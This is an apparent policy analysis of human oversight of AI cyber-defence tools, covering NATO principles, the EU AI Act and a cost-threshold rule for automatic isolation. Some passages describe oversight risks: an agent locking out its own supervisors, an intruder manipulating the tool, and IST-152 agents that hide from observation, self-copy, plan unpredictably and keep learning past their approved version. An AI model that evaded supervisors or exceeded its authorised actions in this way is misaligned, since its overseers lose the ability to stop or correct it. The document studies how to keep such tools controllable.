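- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it has produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action beforehand. The Act requires such a check only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A tool that blocks accounts by itself while an analyst watches could therefore satisfy Article 14, if the analyst understood the tool and could undo the block. A system with the human out of the loop would be much harder to defend, since nobody could interrupt it in time.

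Article 14 resembles NATO's governability principle but usefully goes further by including the power to reverse an output and addressing the overseer's weaknesses as well as the machine's. The phrase "safe state" is also worth borrowing for a military specification. A blocking tool in a safe state might stop making new blocks, leave existing ones visible and easy to lift, and hand over to a simpler filter.

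Under Article 26, the deployer has a related duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this duty survived the 2026 amendments. Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook. An analyst on the night shift may understand that the tool has blocked the wrong person but still need a manager's permission to lift the block.

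As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union said it delayed them because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another postponement.

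Systems already on the market get a further concession. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling it without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities face a separate final deadline. The concession is less useful for security software, which suppliers update constantly, than for products such as lift controllers. A supplier that replaced the language model inside a security product would find it hard to argue that the design had not changed.

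### Whether cyber defence tools are high-risk at all

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed use closest to cyber defence is critical infrastructure. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, this covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

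Recital 55 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. This would exclude a tool used only to secure a power company's network. The Commission takes the same view in its draft guidelines, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Commission gives the example of AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, which is high-risk because it directly protects people and the building. AI used solely to keep hackers out of the same centre is not high-risk.

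Article 14 would therefore not apply to most cyber defence tools even if no military used them. However, the exemption is weaker than it appears, for several reasons.

Recital 55 is part of the Act's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but have no binding force of their own, and a court cannot use one to set aside an article. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either. The Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presented them as a draft in September.

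Under the binding definition, which the Digital Omnibus rewrote, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. A tool that wrongly disconnects the controller of a water pump might be one of them. Recital 55 would still exempt a tool meant "solely" for cybersecurity, but not one that can also open valves or shut down pumps.

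Connected devices are another uncertain area. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission has treated AI that provides cybersecurity in internet-connected devices as high-risk through EU rules on radio equipment. That position predates the Digital Omnibus and is harder to sustain under its narrower idea of a safety function. A supplier who builds a security monitor into a wireless device should still check whether the position applies.

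A buyer can also make a tool high-risk by changing its purpose. Annex III includes AI meant to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. Security tools often score how unusual each person's activity is, and a personnel department might want to use those scores to judge staff. That would be a different purpose from catching intruders, and it would probably make the system high-risk. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose in this way takes on the provider's obligations, so the buyer could acquire duties it had not planned for.

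### One product, two buyers

A company might sell the same version of a program to a civilian hospital and to an army. The program learns how people normally use a network, raises an alarm when something looks wrong, and can block an account or disconnect a computer.

The company cannot rely on the military exclusion, because it also markets the product for civilian use. If the program runs on a general-purpose AI model, the model's developer has had obligations since August 2025, including keeping technical documentation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Companies that build products on the model receive part of that documentation, so the army buys from a better-informed supplier even though the law does not apply to the army itself.

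Article 14 of the AI Act would probably not apply to the hospital's program even after 2027, because hospitals are not on the critical infrastructure list and the program is for cybersecurity. It would apply if a manufacturer built the program into a networked medical device as a safety component and the device needed outside certification. Organisations that use AI must already take measures to develop their employees' understanding of it, but since the European Union softened this duty in July 2026, they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

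Most of the hospital's obligations come from other laws. NIS2 generally covers all but the smaller healthcare providers, so the hospital has to manage its cyber risks and report serious incidents. EU data protection law applies because the program reads staff logins and may see patient data. None of these laws specifically requires a person to approve blocking a doctor's account during an emergency. The hospital has to work out whether approval is needed by looking to its general duties to manage risk and keep patients safe.

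The army's military use falls outside both the AI Act and NIS2, but some other laws still apply. According to *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, defence procurement law shapes testing, cybersecurity requirements, audit rights and control over updates. Export controls may restrict the transfer of software, models and training data, and data protection law may apply where the program handles personal data. If the army belongs to a NATO member, the Principles of Responsible Use apply as a political commitment.

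The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products but excludes those developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security. As a result, an army that orders a special military version of a product loses the protection it would get by buying the standard version, and has to write equivalent terms into the contract.

| Rule | Hospital | Army |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 on human oversight | Probably not, unless the tool's role changes | No, for military use |
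| AI Act, staff understanding of AI | Yes, already | No, for military use |
| NIS2 | Generally yes | No; non-binding recommendations |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, through the supplier | Yes for the standard version, no for one made only for defence |
| Data protection | EU law | Depends on the activity and national law |
| NATO principles | No | Political commitment, if the state is an Ally |

Neither buyer has a clear legal rule on human approval, so each buyer's contract and own instructions will determine who can stop the tool and who can reverse a block. Outside authorities can question the hospital after an incident, while the army may answer only to its own chain of command.

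### The Defence Fund's condition on weapons

The EU attaches a condition on human control to some military technology through the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint defence research and development. The Fund's 2021 regulation bars it from financing lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over choosing targets and deciding to attack when the strikes are against humans. The regulation makes an exception for early-warning systems and countermeasures with a defensive purpose. The meaning of "meaningful human control" is still disputed, so it is unclear exactly what a project has to show to meet the condition.

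The condition applies to strikes against people, so it does not cover cyber defence measures such as blocking an account. The Fund has no equivalent rule for software that acts on networks. Its regulation provides for an ethics screening of proposals, including those for cyber defence, but the screening sets no general level of human oversight for cyber projects.

The Fund is paying for the kind of autonomy that the condition restricts in weapons. CMS describes AIDA (Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent), a project to develop AI agents that can act autonomously and semi-autonomously at every stage of a cyber incident. Another project, EU-GUARDIAN, led by the Spanish company Indra, is building AI to automate incident handling across military networks. Its budget is €13.5 million, according to Besliu. It was one of three cyber defence projects that the Commission selected in the Fund's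 2021 round, at a cost of almost €40 million.

The difference in treatment is generally reasonable, because a person can usually undo a wrong block but not a wrong strike. It is harder to justify where a network action has physical effects, as when a tool disconnects the server that feeds a counter-drone system during an attack. People could die as a result, but the Fund's condition would not apply because the tool selects no human target. A project team that wants to address this case has to do so in its own design.

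### The Defence Agency's voluntary guidance

The European Defence Agency has tried to fill some of the gaps in the law. Clapp describes an agency project on what armed forces should require of AI before they trust it, covering technical robustness, safety, traceability, accountability and rules for data. A related project maps out what a common EU framework for validating and certifying military AI would need. The agency starts from requirements that engineers can test and works towards a shared vocabulary, because member states do not all mean the same thing by AI.

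The agency has no power to legislate, so its 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence cannot oblige a ministry to keep a person in or on the loop. But a ministry can make a recommendation from the paper binding on its supplier by copying it into a contract. That would give the agency's guidance more practical effect on a military network than the AI Act has, though only in the states that choose to use it.

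### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

Critics of the military exclusion argue that the EU has regulated only the less dangerous uses of AI. Torregrosa Basco finds a "near-complete lack of regulation" of AI in warfare, one of its most harmful uses. Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, told Besliu that checking a military system only when it enters the civilian market is too late. By then, regulators cannot fully examine how developers collected the data, trained the model or chose their assumptions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX added that such systems keep changing, so one check would not be enough.

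Kulueva, writing for the European Student Think Tank, argues that if each member state uses AI trained on different data, a cyberattack on one of them may look different to the others, and governments may respond in conflicting ways. The risk is real, but extending the AI Act would do little to reduce it, because two systems can meet every requirement for high-risk AI and still give different answers about who attacked whom. Joint exercises and shared incident data would probably help more.

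Gambula disputes the idea that military AI has no governance, since defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that he calls "de facto mandatory". But these standards only help with human oversight if they include a requirement for it. The European frameworks he mentions deal with technical interoperability and cooperation between states, and each state decides whether to adopt them. He shows that an enforcement mechanism exists, but not that it currently enforces any rule about who can stop an AI.

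No EU body tracks EU-funded systems after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the Defence Fund is an instrument for research and development and "does not go further than that". Indra, which leads EU-GUARDIAN, also sells its IndraMind product for both defence and civilian infrastructure. Selling to both markets would make it easy for Indra to move military software into civilian use, but it does not show that any has moved.

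Critics of the AI Act's military exclusion may be focusing mainly on the wrong provision for cyber defence. If the EU abolished the exclusion, an army's network security tool would be treated like a hospital's, which is outside the high-risk class and has no Article 14 duties. The exclusion matters much more for AI that identifies people or selects targets, and most of the critics' examples, such as facial recognition, involve such systems. Binding rules on automated containment would require changing both the Act's treatment of cybersecurity and its military exclusion.

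Torregrosa Basco makes a more modest proposal that could apply to cyber tools. A full EU law on military AI would probably need a treaty change, but the EU can already attach conditions to its funding. The Defence Fund's condition on weapons is a precedent. A similar condition for projects such as AIDA could require that operators be able to reverse every action an agent takes, or that the agent stay inside the authorised network. It would not cover commercial AI models that armed forces buy directly, which is a serious limitation now that NATO uses OpenAI's models.

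Others worry that the Act already burdens defence too much. Greene (2024), in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*, argued before the Act's final adoption that useful military AI usually starts as a commercial product, so rules for civilian AI slow down military AI despite the Act's military exclusion. He wanted the Commission to work more closely with NATO on future AI laws, and governments to involve private firms in national defence projects from the start, which would keep more of the work outside the Act. The European Commission acknowledged in 2022 that the EU's defence industry relies heavily on civilian products for cyber defence, which supports his premise.

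Greene's conclusion is weaker for security tools than for AI in general. A tool used solely for cybersecurity probably has no high-risk obligations to meet, and the EU has postponed those obligations anyway. But a company still has to work out whether its monitor counts as a safety component, whether a customer's use would change the answer, and whether its next update would end the concession for existing products. Large AI developers have lawyers for this, but most European cybersecurity companies are small or medium-sized, and he expected such firms to struggle most with the legal uncertainty.

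## Deciding which actions the AI may take without approval

NATO's principles and EU law do not specify whether a person must approve a containment action, so the network owner has to decide this for each action before the AI tool goes live. The decision depends on whether the action is reversible, how much harm it would do if the AI is wrong, how soon it has to happen, whose network it affects, and who has the authority to order it.

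A system's owner can weigh reversibility, harm and speed against one another when deciding which actions the AI may take without approval. None of these can make up for a lack of ownership or authority. For example, urgency does not give a NATO analyst the right to change settings on another country's server.

### Sorting the actions

Raising an alert changes nothing on the network, so the AI can do it without human approval. A false alert wastes some of an analyst's time, though many false alerts wear down the people who have to check the remaining ones.

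Isolating a computer means cutting its connections while leaving it switched on. The AI can isolate a staff laptop without waiting for approval while an analyst watches, because the analyst can reconnect it in minutes and the harm is one person's interrupted work. A server that feeds radar tracks to a counter-drone system can also be reconnected, but that does not undo any harm done while the drone defences went without those tracks, even if the outage lasted only ten minutes. Whether isolation is reversible therefore depends as much on what happens during the outage as on whether the computer can be reconnected.

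Disabling an ordinary user's account is just as mild. But programs also log in to one another through "service accounts", and blocking one of those can stop a radar feed. Administrators' accounts need special care because analysts use them to reverse the AI's mistakes. If the AI locks out the people who supervise it, there is no longer a human on the loop.

An AI can write a patch and test it on a copy of the system without approval. Installing the patch on live machines is riskier because it can crash a program that depended on the old behaviour, and some patches change stored data in ways that only a backup can reverse. On ordinary computers, the AI can install the patch in stages, starting with a few machines, while someone watches for failures. The AI should wait for a person's approval before patching a server that is in use during an operation. If attackers are already using the flaw,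 the AI can often switch off the vulnerable feature in the meantime, which is easier to undo than a patch.

Shutting down a whole service, such as email or a logistics application, should need approval because it harms everyone who depends on the service, and the AI may not know who they are. NATO may not know either. Dylan Browne, the head of NCIA, said in December 2026 that the agency lacked adequate information on how many people use some of its applications and what they do with them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يعيد «الناتو» تشكيل بنيته الرقمية لمواكبة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتهديدات السيبرانية؟* The agency plans to start developing ways to measure this within six months. Until it has them, nobody can reliably estimate the harm of shutting down one of those applications by mistake.

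The tool should not be able to act on a network that somebody else owns. Requiring an analyst's approval would not help, because the analyst has no more authority there than the tool does.

NATO and the EU have published no allocation of this kind. On a NATO headquarters network, the five tests point to something like the following:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if the AI is wrong | Speed needed | Who can authorise it | Oversight |
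|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Yes | An analyst's time | Seconds | Head of monitoring | Out of the loop |
| Isolate a staff laptop | Yes, in minutes | One person's work | Minutes | Network owner, in advance | On the loop |
| Isolate an operational server | Yes, but not the gap in service | Possibly lives | Minutes | Commander of the operation | In the loop, with narrow exceptions agreed beforehand |
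| Disable an ordinary account | Yes | One person's access | Minutes | Network owner, in advance | On the loop |
| Disable an administrator or service account | Usually | Defenders or whole programs locked out | Minutes | Senior network manager | In the loop |
| Patch ordinary computers | Usually | Crashes on many machines | Hours, sometimes less | Network owner, in advance | On the loop, in stages |
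| Patch an operational server | Not always | A failure during operations | Hours, sometimes less | Commander and network manager | In the loop |
| Shut down a service | Yes, often slowly | Everyone who relies on it | Varies | Service owner and commander | In the loop |
| Act on someone else's network | Often not | Legal and diplomatic trouble | Any | The owner, or a state acting under its own law | Closed to the tool |

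### How fast attackers move

The case for letting the AI act before a human approves rests on speed. Defenders have to patch a newly discovered software flaw before attackers use it, and contain an intrusion before it spreads to a second machine. Security companies call the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to the next "breakout time".

The figures NATO officials have given publicly concern patching. In May 2026, NATO's senior cyber official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, said AI could shorten the time from finding a flaw to exploiting it from perhaps weeks to a few hours, Digi24 reported. In December, he said that attackers could until now take years to exploit a flaw they had identified, while defenders could take weeks or months to patch one, and that the span "could potentially be reduced to hours, even minutes", according to The Irish Times' *'There is real pressure'*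 (2026). His baseline for exploitation changed from weeks to years in seven months. Both statements describe what AI could do without reporting a measurement, so they support faster patching but do not establish a deadline for it.

Measurements from NATO's own networks are harder to find. When Asharq Al-Awsat asked how many AI-supported attacks the alliance sees, Browne gave no number and said it was hard to tell attacks by people from attacks in which people use AI agents. Browne said annual spending on protecting NATO's digital systems had risen about tenfold, but didn't say over what period. The increase is good evidence that NATO takes the threat seriously, but not about breakout time.

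One small piece of evidence suggests that people can sometimes keep up with an attack. At Cyber Coalition 2026, an exercise that did not use AI, one of Ireland's two teams lost control of a simulated power grid for "maybe 10 or 15 minutes" before recovering it, Sandra Murphy of the Irish Defence Forces told The Irish Times. But the team had come to Dublin expecting an attack that week, and staff on an ordinary night shift would have no such warning.

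An owner can get a better figure by hiring security testers to break into a copy of the network and timing them. Suppose they can use each machine they control to compromise one more every 10 minutes, and that approval to isolate a machine takes 25 minutes: 8 for the alert to reach the top of the queue, 7 for the analyst to read it, and 10 to find the officer who can approve it. An intruder who starts with one machine would hold two after 10 minutes and four after 20. When approval arrives, isolating the first machine achieves little because three others are compromised.

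Letting the analyst decide without finding the officer would cut the wait to 15 minutes, and the intruder would hold two machines instead of four. But the analyst would still be too late to stop the first jump, which the intruder makes in 10 minutes. Only an action that needs no fresh approval can reliably stop that jump in this case, and the tool will sometimes isolate a machine that nobody has attacked.

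### A rule for acting at once

Whether the AI should isolate a computer without approval depends on the probability p that the alert is real, the loss Cf from isolating a healthy computer, and the loss Cd from leaving a compromised one connected until a person decides.

If the tool isolates at once, it makes a mistake when the alert is false, which has a chance of 1 − p. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × Cf. If the tool waits, the headquarters suffers the loss from delay when the alert is real, so the expected cost of waiting is p × Cd. Acting at once is cheaper when:

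(1 − p) × Cf < p × Cd

Adding p × Cf to both sides gives Cf < p × (Cf + Cd), and so the tool should act at once when:

**p > Cf / (Cf + Cd)**

Both harms can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same one. Wrongly isolating a laptop might lose 2 hours of work. If the delay lets the intruder reach three more machines, finding and rebuilding them might take 200 hours. The threshold for the laptop is then 2/202, or about 1 per cent. Wrongly isolating a command server that 250 people need for two hours loses 500 hours of work. If the damage from delay would again take 200 hours to repair, the threshold is 500/700, or about 71 per cent.

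The same alert can therefore justify isolating one machine at once but not another. If 30 per cent of past alerts of this type were real, isolating the laptop at once loses an expected 1.4 hours, while waiting loses an expected 60. For the command server, isolating loses an expected 350 hours and waiting still loses 60, so the tool should call someone.

A shorter approval time raises both thresholds. If approval took 15 minutes and the intruder reached one extra machine instead of three, Cd might fall to about 67, and the thresholds would rise to about 3 per cent for the laptop and 88 per cent for the server. Spending money on faster human decisions therefore reduces the number of cases in which the machine has to act alone.

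The 71 per cent threshold depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a delay costs the same on both machines, although an intruder on a command server can probably do far more damage. If Cd for the server were 2,000, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The second is that a correct isolation costs nothing, although isolating a compromised server 25 minutes early also takes away 25 minutes of service. If that costs 100, the gain from acting early falls from 200 to 100, and the threshold rises to 500/600, or 83 per cent. An owner who can't estimate these costs to within a factor of two or three should require human approval before the server is isolated.

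Engineering can also reduce the costs. If a standby server can take over quickly enough to cut the cost of a wrong isolation from 500 to 100, the threshold drops from 71 to 33 per cent. The tool can isolate a laptop provisionally and ask the analyst to confirm, so the user of a healthy machine loses 25 minutes instead of two hours. The owner then has to decide what happens if nobody answers. A laptop should probably stay isolated, but staying connected may be the safer default for a server that people's lives depend on.

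The value of p, the chance that an alert is real, needs the most care, because it is not the same as a tool's own "99 per cent confidence". Suppose a headquarters has 10,000 logins a day, one of them by an intruder, and the tool catches 99 per cent of intruders but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest logins. It will raise about 100 false alerts for each real one, so p is about 1 per cent, almost exactly the threshold for isolating a laptop. Isolating a laptop after every alert would waste about 200 hours of work a day to prevent a loss of 200 hours. The only sound way to estimate p is from a record of how earlier alerts of the same type turned out.

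The rule also applies to only one alert at a time. Isolating one laptop by mistake does 2 units of harm, but isolating all 400 in a headquarters on the same morning does far more than 800, because the people who would have covered for each other are all offline. A cap solves most of this problem. For example, the tool could isolate up to ten laptops an hour by itself and need approval for any more. The cap would also limit an intruder who tries to trick the tool into shutting down the headquarters.

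### The agent designed for when nobody can answer

IST-152, a research task group under NATO's Science and Technology Organization, has argued that in some places no human will be available to approve an AI's actions. The group started work in 2016, published a design for an autonomous cyber defence agent in 2018 and released a major revision in 2019. The revision, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2019), describes software that runs on a single vehicle, ship or drone and fights malware that has already got in.

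The agent has five main functions:

- *Sensing and world state identification* collects data from the vehicle's systems and from the agent itself, then compares them with patterns learned earlier. A pattern that suggests an anomaly or a risk triggers planning.
- *Planning and action selection* searches a repertoire of responses for ones that could resolve the problem. It ranks the options by criteria such as cost, risk and time to take effect, removes steps that don't suit the situation and adds precautions.
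- *Action execution* carries out the plan in order. It checks whether each step worked and whether the system then changed as expected, and adjusts the plan if not.
- *Collaboration and negotiation* lets the agent consult other agents, a command centre or a person when it cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion alone.
- *Learning* uses feedback from the agent's actions to improve the other functions.

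Kott and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which an armoured-type vehicle is parked in camp for maintenance. Infected maintenance equipment plants malware in the vehicle's management system, where an agent is logging the session. Once the equipment is gone, the malware probes for the battle management system, which crews use to report their position and receive tasks. The agent detects this and warns the agents on the vehicle's other systems. The malware still gets into the battle management system and changes a configuration file, but the agent there detects that the change was made outside scheduled maintenance. By the time the malware tries to take over a radio channel, the agent on the communications system is rejecting changes made without special privileges. The agents then isolate their systems and start recovery, and the maintenance team investigates.

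The example shows well how the parts fit together, but it tests the easy case. The vehicle never left camp, could send alerts to a command post, and had mechanics close by. The group's argument for autonomy is about vehicles with none of these advantages.

*Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) makes the most direct case for letting the AI act without approval. It argues that cyber experts will always be scarce on the battlefield, that humans will react too slowly, and that the connection to any expert may be poor or missing. The enemy may jam the radio, or the vehicle may keep silent to avoid detection. A crew under fire has neither the time nor the training to hunt malware, and a drone has no crew on board to do it.

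The missing connection is the strongest of these reasons, because faster staff and better procedures cannot fix it. Slowness depends on the case, as the Irish team's recovery shows, and scarcity depends partly on budgets. A hypothetical timeline in the report's appendices is titled "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", which conveys the pace the designers had in mind. A person can't approve each step at that pace, but can decide beforehand which steps the agent may take.

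Theron and colleagues also reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the threshold rule. They would leave office systems and peacetime command systems to human-run security centres, and use autonomous defence for communication systems, weapon systems and command systems in combat. The most critical machines would therefore get the most autonomy, even though a wrong action there would do the most harm.

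The rule can accommodate this if Cd, the cost of delay, changes. Waiting takes 25 minutes for the command server at headquarters, but for a vehicle under radio silence it could last the rest of the mission and lead to the loss of the vehicle and its crew. If Cf stays at 500 and Cd rises from 200 to 5,000, the threshold falls from 71 to about 9 per cent. The agent's permissions should shrink again when the connection returns, because the crew can then ask for help. Kott and colleagues intend something close to this, with agents working under human control "when ordered to do so and when conditions permit".

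The designers write that there is no guarantee that the agent's actions will preserve the data and functions of friendly computers, and that commanders have to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. Under their design, the agent may delete or quarantine software only on the computer where the agent resides, and only under rules of engagement, the orders that define when and how forces may act. It may copy itself to another friendly computer only in exceptional, well-specified conditions. A remote controller must be able to observe, direct and change the agent whenever communications allow. Theron and colleagues add that the agent might call a human supervisor to avoid a wrong decision, switch to a fail-safe mode or, as a last resort, destroy itself.

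Some of the requirements conflict with human control. The agent has to hide from the malware it is hunting, so it sends as little as possible, yet a supervisor on the loop needs regular messages. Its plans must be "nonobvious to the adversary", which may make them hard for its own commander to anticipate too. The 2018 paper describes unpredicted group behaviour among agents as potentially useful because it could disturb enemy software. That may be true, but a commander cannot sensibly approve in advance a behaviour that nobody has specified.

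IST-152's work is research that NATO has not adopted as policy. When the group published, it knew of no agent with these abilities. It also left important parts for later work, including how agents negotiate with each other and how an agent revises its plan partway through.

### What officials promise and what the tools do

In 2026, NATO publicly stresses the need to maintain human control over AI systems, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*. Yeni Şafak reports the same emphasis in the Crossed Swords exercise. Neither statement specifies which actions need a person's approval.

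Wanda Jones-Heath, the principal cyber adviser to the US Department of the Air Force, said in October 2026 that "the human must always make a decision", quoted in MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser*. She saw AI's role as sorting data for analysts in security operations centres, and worried that their skills would fade if AI did all the work. Taken literally, her rule would forbid even ordinary traffic filters. It makes more sense if a human can approve a type of action, such as blocking known malicious addresses, rather than each instance of it.

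Rainer Beeck, a senior officer on NATO's cyberspace staff, wants the alliance to change "at the speed of the threat, not at the speed of our bureaucracy", The Irish Times reported. Approval chains are part of that bureaucracy, so officials who want both speed and control will need to say which approvals they would give up.

So far NATO has had little need to choose, because the AI it is known to use mostly finds and fixes software flaws. Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* reports that Browne described tools for testing NATO's defences and for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The work uses more than 10 billion tokens, the units of text that language models process, every day with one supplier. Browne wants to add a second model to compare results and expose gaps. NATO is also interested in software agents that continuously check whether its systems follow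 its security rules. These checks can run with humans out of the loop at little risk, provided the agent reports violations and leaves the corrections to someone else.

In similar work outside NATO itself, Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the search and checked the findings on real devices, and the manufacturer released the fixes, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026).

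IST-152 distinguished its agent, which was meant to defeat malware already inside a system, from the programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a US competition in finding and fixing flaws automatically. NATO's use of AI has grown fastest in finding and fixing flaws. This work is also easier to supervise, because someone can test a patch before installing it, while nobody can test a response to an active intruder in advance.

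Browne told Asharq Al-Awsat that NCIA's use of AI was still at a fairly early stage and limited in complexity, with small models and internal chat tools that had been running for about a year. NATO has also been cautious about using AI in its exercises. During the 2025 edition of Cyber Coalition, it tested a chatbot to help commanders read a situation and suggest responses, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz. A year later, the planners used no AI within the exercise, and The Irish Times cited security and ethical concerns. There is therefore no public evidence that NATO has tried letting an agent contain intruders in its largest cyber exercise, although commercial products can already do some of this automatically.

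### Effects on other people's networks

The threshold rule does not help when the target is outside the authorised network. Even if an alert is 99 per cent certain and the attacker's rented server is easy to wipe, the server is in another state's territory and belongs to a company there.

NATO cannot supply the missing permission to act on foreign servers. According to the Atlantic Council, the Allies' cyber capabilities stay under national command even when NATO requests them. A NATO commander therefore has no authority over those servers to delegate to an AI tool. An Ally might act under its own law, and its government would then be responsible for the result.

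A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether an operator types the command or a program chooses it. The criteria that the Tallinn paper found in national legal positions concern an operation's consequences. On that reading, autonomy does not change whether an operation is lawful. It does make it harder for a government to show that anyone took care, because the government would have to explain why it let a program act on a network it had never mapped.

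*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, takes a similar view of escalation. It finds that whether an action crosses a threshold depends on its actual effect, and that using AI does not by itself raise or lower that threshold. But it also finds that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error, misperception and miscalculation. For example, if a defensive agent disabled a foreign hospital's server because an attacker was hiding on it, the state that owns the hospital would see the damage before it heard the explanation.

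Defenders can also cause harm abroad through actions inside their own network. If a tool cuts a NATO gateway to stop an intruder, an Ally that receives its radar picture through that gateway loses the picture. The network's owner should list such links, keep a phone number for the Ally at the other end of each, and treat cutting one as an operational decision.

Commercial cloud services make the boundary even less clear. NATO now allows work at its Restricted level, the lowest classified level, in commercial clouds, and Browne said it had put public cloud services on 15,000 devices, Computertrends reported. NATO controls the accounts and data there, while the provider owns the machines. A containment tool can reasonably suspend a NATO user's cloud account, but it should not act on the provider's equipment unless the contract allows it.

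States can give each other permission before a crisis. According to natoaktual.cz, Tyler Smith, a US Air Force major and one of the lawyers at Cyber Coalition 2025, said they were trying to find out whether countries could agree in advance, so that nobody had to improvise. The exercise director, Brian Caplan, explained that an intruder can move from one country to the next, and an effect in one can spill over into others. Every national team in the 2026 exercise had lawyers on hand.

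An advance agreement would have to be specific enough for an AI agent to check its actions against. For example, it could state that "Estonia permits NATO's centre to block these 40 accounts on this shared system for up to one hour", and an engineer can build that limit into the tool's permissions. A general promise such as "Allies will cooperate" is too vague to check. The government that owns the system would have to sign the agreement and could withdraw its consent at any time.

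### Whether pre-authorisation is human control

Pre-authorisation is the obvious way to respond to an intruder who can act within 10 minutes while keeping officials' promises of human control. A person still decides what the AI may do, but does so in advance. Whether that counts as human control depends on what the person knew when deciding.

A pre-authorised action, such as isolating a system, does not have a human in the loop, because nobody approves the specific action before it happens. Pre-authorisation determines whether the tool may act, but the level of oversight still depends on whether somebody is watching. A supplier who counts a signature from months earlier as approval is using the term "human in the loop" wrongly.

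There is still a good case for treating advance approval as human control. A commander who decides in advance can ask a lawyer, check what depends on each server and argue with the engineers, which an analyst cannot do at three in the morning with an intruder on the network. Armed forces already work this way with people, through rules of engagement that set out in advance when a sentry should act.

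That comparison has a weak point, because a sentry judges whether the conditions have arisen and can answer for that judgement afterwards. With an AI tool, the commander writes the condition ("the account is compromised") and the software decides whether it holds. The more interpretation the condition needs, the more of the decision passes to the machine. "Block any account that logs in from an address on this list" leaves almost nothing to interpret. "Block any account that behaves suspiciously" lets the software determine what counts as suspicious, so a commander who signs that order is closer to approving whatever the software blocks.

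Circumstances can also change after a commander signs the permission. A commander who allows a tool to isolate a radar server automatically during maintenance has not allowed it to do so during a drone attack. The permission should therefore depend on the state of operations as well as the network, and lapse when the drone defences go on alert. This requires either a feed from the operations room to the tool or an officer assigned to switch the permission off. Network engineers writing the specification alone could easily leave out both.

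For the staff laptops in the earlier example, a defensible permission might let the tool isolate any laptop on the headquarters list when it finds malware from a named category, up to ten an hour, provided it notifies the duty analyst at once. The analyst could reconnect any laptop without asking a superior. The commander could suspend the permission with one call, and it would end after 90 days or when the supplier changes the model. Someone would review every isolation the next morning, and a rise in mistaken isolations would suspend the permission until the commander had looked at it.

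This is a fairly strong form of human control, because the commander could predict what the tool would do and has limited how often it can be wrong. A similar arrangement could cover a few actions on an operational server, such as blocking one outside address while leaving the radar feed alone. It could not cover everything the IST-152 agent might do, because that agent composes its own plans. A commander can set which computer such an agent may touch, which files it may never delete and when it must stop, but cannot control the plan it makes within those limits.

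IST-152 also wanted its agent to learn during operations and apply what it learned immediately, because enemy malware keeps changing. After a month in the field, the agent would behave somewhat differently from the version the commander had approved. An owner could let it learn new signs of malware but freeze its set of actions and its thresholds, so that it recognises more attacks without gaining new powers. Any change to the set of actions would then need a new signed approval.

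## Making human approval an effective check

When an AI system needs a person's approval to isolate the server that feeds the drone defences, that approval is a safeguard only if the person could realistically refuse. If an analyst approves every request, the approval step adds a few minutes' delay and a name in the log, but the AI in effect makes the decision.

### What the approver needs

The approver needs enough time to read the evidence before the action loses its value. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour, one every five minutes. When an intruder moves faster than that, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective review, recommends pre-authorisation instead of an approval queue.

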